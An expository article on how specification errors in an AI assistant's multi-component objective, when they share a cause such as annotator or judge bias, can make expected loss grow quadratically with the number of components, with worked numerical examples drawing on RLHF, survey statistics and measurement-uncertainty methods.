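# Specification errors that share a cause, and how their cost grows with the number of components in an objective

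## What specification errors are and why their source matters

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. For a program that plays a video game, the objective may be just the score. The objective for a general AI assistant has to cover many qualities, because people want answers that are accurate, brief, candid about doubt, safe to act on, civil and well organised, among other things. No one has a complete list of these qualities. Each one is a component of the objective, and d is the number of components.

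A developer can get any component of an objective slightly wrong, for example by putting too much weight on civility or calling for answers a third longer than users would like. A specification error is the gap between what the objective contains for a component and what it should contain. An objective with d components has d such gaps, which together form the error vector, e. If the errors are unrelated, the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to d. If many of them share a cause, it can grow with the square of d, so ten times as many components could mean a hundred times the loss.

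### Weight errors and target errors

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset of rated responses for training assistants. Under its guidelines, participants use a five-point scale to score each response on five components: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A higher correctness score is always better, but the best verbosity score is somewhere between terse and long-winded.

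Because of that difference, an objective can be wrong in two ways. A weight error puts the wrong value on an increase in a component. For example, the objective might count a gain in accuracy as worth two gains in candour when it should be worth three. A target error sets the wrong amount of a component to aim for, such as 400-word answers when 300 words would serve users best.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied weight errors, which they call misweighting. In their traffic simulator, the true reward combined commute time with acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions, so a reward with too little weight on acceleration penalizes emissions too lightly. They built four misweighted rewards across simulations of traffic, an epidemic and an Atari game. In their summary, they list only one of the four as lowering the true reward, a traffic reward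 with too light a penalty for changing lanes, although longer training on the misweighted Atari reward eventually did harm too. A wrong weight therefore often does little harm, at least for small agents in simulators.

Target errors are harder to see in data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor dataset, helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943 with correctness scores and 0.060 with verbosity scores. The low correlation for verbosity could mean that a moderate level is best, which a correlation coefficient can miss because it only measures linear relationships, or that raters don't care about length. Neither correlation measures errors, since correctness and helpfulness can rise together simply because correct answers help people.

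Both kinds of error assume that a right answer exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that some tasks have no single correct preference, because some users like detail that others find tiresome. An error in the target for length therefore has a definite size only once someone has decided which users the assistant is for.

Leaving a component out of an objective is a weight error as large as the weight itself, so arithmetic for small errors does not cover it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. True utility rises at first, then falls as optimisation takes resources from the two missing attributes. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, it can fall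 without limit.

### Why a small error costs roughly its square

Most components have diminishing returns. For example, the first hundred words of an answer give the user most of what they need, the next hundred add some useful detail, and eventually more words only slow the user down. A utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a value) is concave if each further unit adds less value than the one before.

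Suppose an answer of x hundred words is worth 6x − x² points. The first hundred words add 5 points, the second hundred add 3 and the third add 1. A fourth hundred takes 1 away. The best length is 300 words, worth 9 points. Now put a target error into the objective:

| Length the objective favours | Error, in hundreds of words | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 350 words | 0.5 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
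| 400 words | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 500 words | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Doubling the error quadruples the loss. The curve is flat at its peak, so a small error barely changes the value, and that change comes from the curve's bending. If u is a smooth utility function with its peak at x*, an error e reduces utility by about ½ × |u″(x*)| × e², where u″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends. Here u″ is −2, so the loss is exactly e². Economists and mathematicians call such a loss second-order.

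Weight errors follow the same rule indirectly, because a wrong weight does harm by moving the system away from the best outcome. Suppose accuracy and candour share a fixed amount of training effort, and the value of the result is ½ ln a + ½ ln c, where a and c are their shares. The best split is half and half. An objective with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 leads to a 55–45 split, which lowers the value by about 0.005. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 double the error and lower the value by about 0.020.

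The same fact appears in economics. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* recounts that in 1985 Akerlof and Yellen called behaviour "near rational" if the person's loss, compared with perfect maximisation, is second-order in the size of the shock. They then showed that when a fraction of firms behave this way, the effect on the whole economy can be first-order, meaning proportional to the shock itself. Their mechanism is unrelated to AI objectives, but it shows that small private losses don't guarantee a small total effect.

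The square rule applies only when the choice can vary smoothly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a counterexample in which an agent can take only action 0 or action 1. The true utility is 1 after action 1 and 1 − 2ε after action 0, while the faulty utility is 1 − ε after either. The faulty utility is off by only ε for each action, but it no longer favours action 1, so an agent using it can always take action 0 and lose 2ε at every step. Halving the error therefore halves the loss, rather than quartering it as it would under the square rule. An assistant faces this kind of choice when it must either answer a request or refuse it, but usually not when it chooses the length of a response.

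### From preference labels to a trained model

Developers rarely write down the weights and targets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences, and in RLHF the components of the objective stay mostly implicit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the training process. Annotators see a prompt with two or more candidate responses and record which they prefer, producing preference data. A separate model, the reward model, trains on this data until it tends to give higher scores to the responses that annotators chose. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

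The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn labels into scores. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance. Each label gives a single judgment on a whole response. Some interfaces let annotators mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one response, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the mark to a yes or no before training the reward model.

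A single score per response has no separate entry for length that an engineer could look up, but the scores will still peak at 400 words if the annotators lean towards long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a "proxy gap" for each response as the true score minus the score used in training. The error vector breaks the same error down by component, which is necessary for asking whether two parts of it share a cause.

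A rubric makes the components of an objective explicit. It lists written criteria for judging responses to a prompt, often with a weight on each. In one template that Lambert reproduces, the weights are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a weight error can be as simple as an 8 where a 5 belongs. But the template has a language model write all the criteria and weights for a prompt, so a single tendency in that model could skew every weight in the list.

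Anything that acts on whole responses can affect many components at once. Such an influence can come from the annotators, the way they are asked, or the model that learns from their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists culture, expertise and fatigue among the influences on human judgement. A tired annotator might check fewer facts and also be more easily swayed by smooth prose, which would distort both the accuracy and candour components.

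The elicitation format (question wording, scale, order and interface) affects everyone who sees it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite an old result from psychology that people who choose A over B in a direct comparison may still rate B higher on a numerical scale. Switching from comparisons to ratings could therefore change the apparent value of several components, even with the same annotators and responses.

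All the labels influence the assistant only through the reward model's scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models may amplify faint patterns in their training data into strong preferences. An assistant trained on the scores then learns those preferences, whatever the annotators meant.

### Correlated raters and correlated components

"Correlated errors" can mean errors shared across raters or errors shared across components of an objective, and the two require different calculations. If a thousand annotators all learnt from one style guide that a proper answer needs 400 words, they share an error in one component, length. If annotators share a weakness for a confident tone, they judge a confident answer to be more accurate, more candid and safer than it is, so one weakness produces errors in three components. This correlation between components can make the cost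 grow with d² instead of d, where d is the number of components.

Suppose someone hires a pool of annotators, trains a reward model on their labels, records the error vector, and repeats the process many times with a fresh pool each time. The error correlation, rho, is how strongly the errors of two components move together from one pool to the next. An auditor can measure agreement between raters within a single pool, but that agreement does not reveal rho. A thousand people can agree perfectly about length even if errors about length and errors about safety are uncorrelated across pools. The members of a pool can also disagree on most individual answers while their average leans the same way on five components.

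Research on label quality is often about the raters. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with language-model judges, is motivated by the concern that judges with the same model family, training data or prompts make similar mistakes, so many matching verdicts may provide little independent evidence. The method considers both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations for their agreement. This is the right question to ask about a single label, but it doesn't address whether a mistake about accuracy tends to come with a mistake about brevity.

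Collecting more labels removes only part of the error in them. In the earlier example of the ideal answer length, suppose each annotator's estimate is off by a shared amount b plus a random amount with standard deviation s, independent from one annotator to the next. The average of n estimates then has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. Suppose b is 50 words and s is 200, or 0.5 and 2 in hundreds of words. Under the loss from the table above, the expected loss is 4.25 points with one estimate, 0.50 with sixteen, 0.29 with a hundred and 0.2504 with ten thousand. More estimates can't bring it below 0.25, which is b², the part due to the shared error.

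Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in annotators' answers is mostly random when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions. It is more doubtful that questions of value do, and in two datasets the researchers found inconsistency that leaned in one direction, which averaging would not remove.

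Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges is low-noise and high-bias. A label from an AI judge costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. A developer who uses AI judges can therefore buy huge numbers of labels that already have little noise, but buying more of them doesn't remove the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put illustrative numbers on a related hypothesis, that stressful working conditions shift what annotators prefer. If a fifth of the labels come from people in a shifted state, and the state raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the whole dataset shifts by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent. More labels of the same kind leave the 3 points where they are. Correlation between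 raters does not change them either; it only makes the estimate less precise. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, a thousand raters are worth about 48 independent ones. (That 0.1 describes raters, and has no bearing on rho between components.)

A shift of only three points amounts to a lead of about 0.12 in the score under the Bradley–Terry model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider an ideally optimised assistant that incurs a penalty of strength λ for straying from the model it started as. The odds of the favoured kind of answer then rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them when λ is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is still an open question whether any real annotator pool has such a shift.

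A developer also cannot tell from averaging which kind of error remains. A badly worded instruction about length and an unrelated mistake in the safety guidelines will both persist however many labels are collected, and so will a preference for confidence that biases both components. To change the shared error, the developer has to change its source by using different annotators, a different way of asking, or a different reward model.

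## Calculating the loss from independent and from shared errors

The loss from an error in a single component, such as the length of an answer, depends on the size of the error and on how sharply utility curves around its peak. With several components, the loss also depends on how the components interact. For example, a long introduction bothers a reader more when the answer also has too many examples.

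### The loss matrix

Let U(x) be the true utility of an outcome, where x lists the levels of all d components, and let x* be the best outcome. An objective with target errors e leads the system to x* + e instead. For small errors, a Taylor expansion (an approximation to a smooth function from its slopes and its bending at one point) gives

U(x* + e) ≈ U(x*) + g′e − ½ e′Ae

Here g lists the slopes of U at x*, and A is the curvature matrix, a d × d table that describes how sharply U bends. The term g′e is the sum of each slope times the matching error, and e′Ae is the sum of each entry of A times the error for its row and the error for its column. All the slopes are zero at a peak, so g′e is zero and the loss is L = ½ e′Ae.

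With two components, this is

L = ½ A₁₁e₁² + ½ A₂₂e₂² + A₁₂e₁e₂

The last part is the cross-term. Suppose the components are worked examples and background, which compete for the reader's time, with A₁₁ = A₂₂ = 1 and A₁₂ = 0.5. The loss is 1.5 when there is one unit too much of both, but only 0.5 when there is one unit too much of one and one unit too little of the other.

Armstrong (2026), in *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification*, proves a version of this result for a provider that offers a few standard service packages, which may not fit every customer exactly. The slope term is zero at each customer's ideal package, so the loss is between half the smallest curvature and half the largest curvature, multiplied by the squared error. If the curvature ranges from 1 to 4 and the squared errors add up to 0.2, the loss is between 0.1 and 0.4. One of Armstrong's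 conditions is that the ideal lies inside the possible range, not at its edge. Invented citations don't meet this condition, because their ideal number is zero, the lowest possible. Utility may already be falling steeply there, so a small error can cause a loss proportional to its size.

Weight errors take one more step, because they do harm by changing what the system chooses. Let e now list how much the objective overstates the value of one more unit of each component. The system maximises U(x) + e′x, so it goes past x* until true utility is falling at the rate e. Moving a distance δ from the peak changes the slopes by −Aδ, so the system stops at δ = A⁻¹e, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A (the matrix that undoes multiplication by A). Treating δ as a target error gives

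L = ½ δ′Aδ = ½ e′A⁻¹e

The earlier examples fit this formula. An answer of x hundred words was worth 6x − x² points, which has a curvature of 2. An objective that overvalues every hundred words by 1 point contains 7x − x² instead, which peaks at 350 words rather than 300. The loss is 0.25 points, which equals ½ × 1²/2. In the example of training effort split between accuracy and candour, the curvature along the split is 4, and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 overstate the slope by 0.2. The formula gives ½ × 0.2²/4 = 0.005, the same loss as before.

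Curvature therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of error:

| Curvature | Loss from a target error of 1 | Loss from a weight error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0625 |

If users need an answer of almost exactly 300 words, a wrong target does a lot of harm, but a wrong weight barely moves the answer's length away from 300. If users hardly care about length, a wrong target does little harm, but a slightly wrong weight can produce very long answers.

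An objective can also contain both kinds of error. When utility is quadratic, the loss is ½ t′At + ½ w′A⁻¹w + t′w, where t lists the target errors and w lists the weight errors. Suppose the objective has a target of 400 words and also gives 1 point too many for every hundred words. The system writes 450 words and the loss is 2.25 points, although the losses would total only 1.25 if the two errors occurred in separate systems. Annotators who like long answers could plausibly cause both errors.

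When there are only target errors or only weight errors, the loss is L = ½ e′Me. The loss matrix, M, is A for target errors and A⁻¹ for weight errors.

### The expected loss

A developer who knew e would simply correct it. What a developer can hope to know is how the errors vary when the source changes, for example when a new annotator pool replaces the old one. Let m be the average error vector over many such draws, and let Σ be the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the d errors. Each off-diagonal entry is a covariance, which is the correlation between two errors times their standard deviations. The expected loss is

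E[L] = ½ tr(MΣ) + ½ m′Mm

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of each entry of M times the matching entry of Σ. The formula follows from writing each error as its average plus a deviation. The terms with a single deviation average to zero, and the product of two deviations averages to their covariance. The formula does not require the errors to be normally distributed.

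With one component and M = 2, the formula gives b² + s²/n, as in the earlier example of n annotators estimating the ideal length of an answer. With more components, a correlation between two errors affects the expected loss only if M has a non-zero entry for that pair. A separable objective has no such entries, which is one reason the square law can fail.

### Errors that add up to a total

*Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, gives an example of a shared error. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. If the ten errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the total would be uncertain by 0.32 ohms. But the standard gives all ten resistors the same error, so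 the errors add up and the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the shared error makes the loss ten times as large as independent errors would.

An objective can have the same structure. Imagine guidelines for a long technical document that set a target length for each of its d parts, such as definitions, caveats and worked examples, and a reader who cares only about the total length. Let each error be the amount by which a target is too long, in hundreds of words, and let the loss be half the square of the total:

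L = ½ (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_d)²

Multiplying out the square shows that every entry of M is 1, so every pair of errors has a cross-term. This is the simplest case that produces the square law.

Suppose each error has an average of zero and variance v, and each pair has correlation rho. The covariance matrix then has d diagonal entries of v and d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries of v × rho. Half their sum is the expected loss:

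E[L] = ½ [dv + d(d − 1) v rho] = ½ v d [1 + (d − 1) rho]

For example, take v = 0.01, so that each target is typically off by 10 words, and rho = 0.05, a correlation that would be hard to see in a scatter plot.

| Parts (d) | Diagonal terms | Cross-terms | Expected loss if independent | Expected loss if rho = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
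| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 5 | about 255 |

Going from 100 parts to 1,000 multiplies the loss by ten if the errors are independent and by about 86 if they are correlated. The second factor is less than 100 because some of the loss comes from the diagonal terms, which grow only tenfold.

The cross-terms contribute as much as the diagonal terms when (d − 1) rho = 1, or d = 1 + 1/rho. This crossover is at 101 components for a correlation of 0.01, 21 for 0.05, and 6 for 0.2. The change from linear to quadratic growth is gradual. With rho at 0.05, doubling d multiplies the loss by 2.4 from 5 to 10 components, by 3.7 from 100 to 200, and by 3.9 from 500 to 1,000.

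A developer can mostly ignore a correlation of 0.05 with five components, but not with a few hundred. The figure for 1,000 parts may be inaccurate, because the typical error in total length is then more than 2,200 words, and the formula is accurate for an error that large only if true utility is quadratic.

The expected loss is also an average over many draws of the source, but a developer who trains one assistant gets only one draw. If the errors are normally distributed and there are 100 parts, the loss is below about 1.35 in half of all draws and above 11.4 in one draw out of twenty.

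A bias that is the same in every draw changes m but not rho. Suppose every annotator pool makes each part 2 words too long on average, in addition to the errors above. The extra loss is ½ (0.02d)², which is 0.08 for 20 parts, 2 for 100 parts and 200 for 1,000 parts. It grows with the square of d even if rho is zero. Comparing one pool with another can't reveal this bias, because every pool has it.

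Weight errors can add up in a similar way if true utility curves very little in the direction where all the components rise together. A⁻¹ is then large in that direction, so many small errors of the same sign can move the system far from the best outcome.

### How one source affects many components

A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of errors could come from a single shared source. The one-source model splits each error into two parts:

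eᵢ = λᵢs + uᵢ

In this model, s is the state of the shared source in a given draw, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The loading λᵢ is the strength and direction of the source's effect on component i. The remainder, uᵢ, is independent of s and of the other remainders. If all the loadings equal λ and each remainder has variance τ², then v = λ² + τ² and rho = λ²/(λ² + τ²).

JCGM's guide recommends the same step for measurements. If one thermometer supplies the temperature corrections for two quantities, their errors may be correlated. An analyst can avoid the correlation by treating the thermometer's calibration as a separate input with its own uncertainty.

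With v = 0.01 and rho = 0.05, the shared source typically moves each part by only about 2.2 words, while the remainder is about 9.7 words. Someone who checked one part at a time would find that the source explains 5 per cent of the variance. But the remainders partly cancel when they add up, and the shared errors do not:

| Parts (d) | Typical total from the remainders | Typical total from the shared source |
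|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 words | 45 words |
| 100 | 97 words | 224 words |
| 1,000 | 308 words | 2,236 words |

The total from the independent errors grows with the square root of d, the number of components, while the total from the shared source grows with d itself, so their squares grow linearly and quadratically. With 100 components, removing all the independent errors would reduce the expected loss only from 2.98 to 2.50, whereas removing the shared source would reduce it to 0.48.

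The loadings need not all have the same sign. Annotators in a hurry might want longer summaries but shorter caveats and derivations. In general, the expected loss is half of (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² plus half the sum of the remainders' variances, so positive and negative loadings cancel in the total. For 100 parts with loadings of the same size as before:

| Positive loadings | Negative loadings | Expected loss |
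|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.08 |
| 75 | 25 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.48 |

In the last row the loss is slightly below the 0.50 for independent errors. If the sign of each loading were random, the square of the loadings' sum would on average grow only in proportion to d, and so would the expected loss. The loss grows quadratically only if the average loading stays away from zero as d increases.

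Errors can cancel more easily in some pairs than in every pair. Any number of errors can move together, but three or more can't all move in opposite directions from one another, because if one error moves opposite to two others, those two tend to move together. If every pair has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(d − 1), where d is the number of components. For 100 components, this limit is about −0.01.

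The loss depends on the entries of M as well as the signs of the loadings. A difficult text needs more explanation than an easy one, so the loss matrix for difficulty and explanation might have a 1 in each diagonal entry and −0.5 off the diagonal. The loss is then 0.5 if the text has one unit too much of both, and 1.5 if it has one unit too much difficulty and one unit too little explanation. For such a pair, a source that pushes both errors in the same direction does less harm than one that pushes them in opposite directions.

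Some shared distortions cause no loss. In the economic model in *How More Taxes Can Be Better Than Less* (1998), a tax on one good reduces welfare, but a uniform tax on all goods does not, provided that the government returns the revenue as lump sums. As the tax spreads to more goods, the total loss rises to a maximum and then falls to zero. Similarly, in the example of accuracy and candour, if an objective inflates both weights by 10 per cent, the best split of the fixed training effort is still half and half.

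### Averages and the design effect

The results change if the loss depends on the average of the errors instead of their total. For example, a developer might rate a product on d criteria, average the ratings, and lose half the square of the error in that average. Dividing the total by d divides the squared loss by d²:

E[L] = ½ v [rho + (1 − rho)/d]

As d grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches a floor of ½ v rho. With the same v and rho as before, the floor is 0.00025.

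| Components (d) | Loss from the average if independent | Loss from the average if rho = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00025 | 0.00049 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00030 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000255 |

The correlated loss is still 1.95, 5.95 and about 51 times the independent loss, as it was for the total, but adding components now reduces the absolute loss. The choice between a total and an average depends on how the errors affect the user. For someone who has to read all of a manual, the total is appropriate, because dividing the score by the number of parts doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

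Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (d − 1) rho a design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It applies to surveys that interview people in clusters. Suppose interviewers visit ten households on each of 100 streets, and answers from the same street have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 1,000 interviews provide as much information about the average as 690 independent ones. The same formula gave the earlier result that a thousand raters are equivalent to 48 independent ones.

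Several recent papers apply the formula to panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The design effect is therefore about 4.1, and the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

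Other panels have the same problem to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, so a test that treated their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation between judges of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.0 independent judges on HelpSteer2 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

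These figures show that the formula works on real errors. Kohli computed the value of every smaller panel that could be formed from the nine judges, and the averages closely followed the predicted curve. However, the judges all answered the same question, so the figures are not estimates of rho between components.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the design effect gives the variance ratio for raw average errors only if all the errors have the same variance. The same condition applies to components. Suppose that 10 of 100 components account for 90 per cent of the total variance, the other 90 share the rest equally, and every pair of errors still has a correlation of 0.05. The expected loss from the total is then about 1.38, compared with 2.98 when the variances are equal. For a given total variance and a positive correlation, the expected loss is highest when the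 variances are equal.

If the variances are equal but the correlations between pairs differ, the formula for the total remains exact as long as rho is the average over all pairs. Kohli also used a method that does not assume equal correlations. It divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which measures the largest variance of the errors along any one direction. The result was 2.16 independent judges, almost the same as 2.18, although the individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

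For components, the eigenvalue gives an upper limit on the loss. Flipping the signs of some loadings does not change this limit, so it would be the same in every row of the table of positive and negative loadings, even though the actual loss falls from 2.98 to 0.48. A developer who doesn't know the signs can use the limit as a worst case.

Correlating the errors rather than the scores is also important. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the design effect for repeated judgements by a language model separately for correct and incorrect responses. Combining the two groups would make an accurate model's errors appear highly correlated, simply because it accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones.

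This algebra is neither new nor difficult, but no published alignment paper appears to state the formula for the components of an objective, though one may exist under different terminology. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) gives a related result in statistics, for experiments in which researchers have misdescribed the treatment that each unit was exposed to. Their estimates still converge on the right answer if the dependence between specification errors, averaged over all pairs of units, shrinks as the sample grows.

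The average correlation over all pairs is equally important for an objective. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with four others and none with the rest, the expected loss from the total error is three times the independent loss, however many components there are. The loss grows with the square of the number of components, d, only if new components keep getting errors from the same source as the old ones.

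## Checking whether quadratic growth applies

Quadratic growth depends on how the components combine as well as on how their errors correlate. In the example of a long technical document, a correlation of 0.05 between errors was enough for quadratic growth because the reader cared only about the total length. If the reader instead judged each part separately and didn't mind the total length, the same errors, with the same correlation, would produce an expected loss that grows only in proportion to d, the number of parts.

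### A direction whose cost grows with d

A shared source with loadings λ contributes ½ λ′Mλ to the expected loss, where M is the loss matrix. If a typical loading has size b, the squares of the loadings add up to about db². Let n be a list of numbers in the same proportions as the loadings, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The contribution is then

½ × db² × n′Mn

The factor n′Mn is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the shared error. Since db² is already proportional to d, the loss grows as d² only if n′Mn also grows in proportion to d.

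For the reader who cares about total length, every entry of M is 1. Then n′Mn equals d if the source lengthens every part equally, and zero if it lengthens half the parts and shortens the other half by the same amount. In general, n′Mn is d times the squared cosine of the angle between the shared error and the direction in which all the parts grow equally. With 75 positive and 25 negative loadings of the same size, the cosine is 0.5, so the source does a quarter of the damage it would do if all the signs agreed.

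For some loss matrices, no direction has curvature that grows with the number of components, d. Suppose readers notice repetition between neighbouring sections of a document but not between distant ones, so that M has 1 in each diagonal entry, 0.5 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The curvature in any direction is at most the largest row sum of absolute values in M, which is 2 here. Shared errors can therefore cause at most twice as much loss as independent errors of the same size, however many sections there are. Loss can grow quadratically only if a typical component interacts with more and more others as d rises.

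The growth of the expected loss in six common cases is as follows:

| Objective | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separable utility | Linear | Linear |
| Diminishing returns to the total, target errors | Linear | Quadratic |
| Diminishing returns to the total, weight errors | Linear | Levels off |
| Fixed budget, equal errors in all weights | Linear | Zero |
| One control for every component | Levels off | Quadratic, then linear |
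| Penalty for departing from a starting model, correlated features | Linear | Quadratic |

### Separable utility

Consider a voice assistant with d settings, such as speaking speed, screen brightness and how early it gives reminders. If the best speaking speed doesn't depend on the brightness, and likewise for every other pair, utility is separable and M has no off-diagonal entries. With curvature a for every setting and error variance v,

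E[L] = ½avd

The correlation rho does not appear in this formula, but it does affect how much the loss varies from one draw of the source to the next. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero,

Var(L) = ½a²v²d[1 + (d − 1)rho²]

The variance grows linearly with d if the errors are independent, and with d² if they are correlated. With a = 1 and v = 0.01:

| Settings (d) | Expected loss | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if rho = 0.5 |
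|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.22 | 3.5 |

With independent errors and 1,000 settings, nearly every draw gives a loss close to 5. With correlated errors, a developer who trains one assistant could easily get a loss twice that large or close to zero. Weak correlations matter much less here, because the formula contains the square of rho. With 100 settings and a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises only from 0.071 to 0.079.

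### Errors that are either present or absent

Some errors have no size, because a belief or an instruction is either right or wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) proves a theorem about such errors for AI systems that coordinate a team by inferring what each teammate knows or wants. They assume the errors are positively associated, a strong form of positive correlation. This arises, for example, when one ambiguous observation makes several beliefs more likely to be wrong.

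Under their theorem, shared errors help if an additional error does less harm when others are already present, and hurt if it does more. In their example, two beliefs are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a task fails when either belief is wrong, independent errors cause failure 36 per cent of the time and fully shared errors only 20 per cent. If the task fails only when both beliefs are wrong, independent errors cause failure 4 per cent of the time and fully shared errors 20 per cent.

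The contrast is much larger with ten beliefs than with two. If the errors are independent, a task that needs all ten beliefs to be right fails 89 per cent of the time, while a task that needs only one to be right almost never fails. If the errors are fully shared, both tasks fail 20 per cent of the time.

A positive off-diagonal entry in the loss matrix means that two errors' harms compound, and a negative entry means that they overlap. If the harms simply add up, sharing a cause doesn't change the average harm, as in the separable case. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, so it doesn't show whether an increase is quadratic or a small constant.

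Beaumaster and Schrater tested their predictions partly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Shared errors reduced the benefit of acting on beliefs about teammates, because one player could no longer make up for another's misreading. Before testing a version where a single mistake can end the game, they predicted that shared errors would help overall, but the helpful and harmful effects cancelled. A developer whose objective contains both kinds of interaction therefore needs to estimate their sizes as well as their signs.

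### Diminishing returns to the total

Many objectives probably fall between the reader who judges each part separately and the reader who cares only about the total. A user may want about 200 words of worked examples and also tire as the whole document gets longer. The curvature matrix is then

A = aI + c11′

Here I is the identity matrix and 11′ is a matrix of ones. The number a is the curvature of each component's own value, and c is the curvature that comes from the total.

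If every target is too high by b, the loss is

L = ½b²(ad + cd²)

The quadratic part overtakes the linear part when d exceeds a/c. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, this happens at ten components.

Weight errors behave differently. If the objective overvalues every component by b, the system increases all of them together until true utility falls at the rate b. Raising every component by one unit lowers each slope by a + cd, so each component rises by only b/(a + cd). The loss is

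L = ½b²d/(a + cd)

As d grows, this levels off at b²/(2c). The table below compares the shared errors with independent errors of the same typical size, using a = 1, c = 0.1 and b = 0.1.

| Components (d) | Target errors, shared | Target errors, independent | Weight errors, shared | Weight errors, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
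| 1,000 | 505 | 5.5 | 0.050 | 5.0 |

With 100 components, a shared cause makes the loss from target errors ten times as large but reduces the loss from weight errors to about one-eleventh. If a system overvalues every component, it tries to produce more of everything, but diminishing returns to the total soon limit the increase. Independent weight errors instead lead it to produce too much of some components and too little of others. This barely changes the total, so diminishing returns do little to limit the damage.

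People who like long answers could therefore cause either a quadratic loss or a small one, depending on how they express that preference. If they write a target length for each part, their errors add up and the loss grows quadratically with the number of parts. If they only compare responses, and a developer uses the comparisons to estimate the value of increasing each component, their preference may produce errors in the weights, with a loss that levels off as components are added.

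### A fixed budget

Now suppose the total is fixed. For example, a summary may have a strict limit of 300 words, which the system has to divide among d topics. If the objective overvalues every word by b, whatever its topic, it adds 300b points to every summary that uses the whole limit. The ranking of those summaries stays the same, so the error does no harm.

Only differences between the weight errors matter. If utility is separable and every component has curvature a, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between each error and the average error, divided by 2a. The expected loss is

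E[L] = (v/2a)(d − 1)(1 − rho)

Correlation reduces this loss. With 50 components, a = 1 and v = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.245 if the errors are independent and 0.17 if rho is 0.3.

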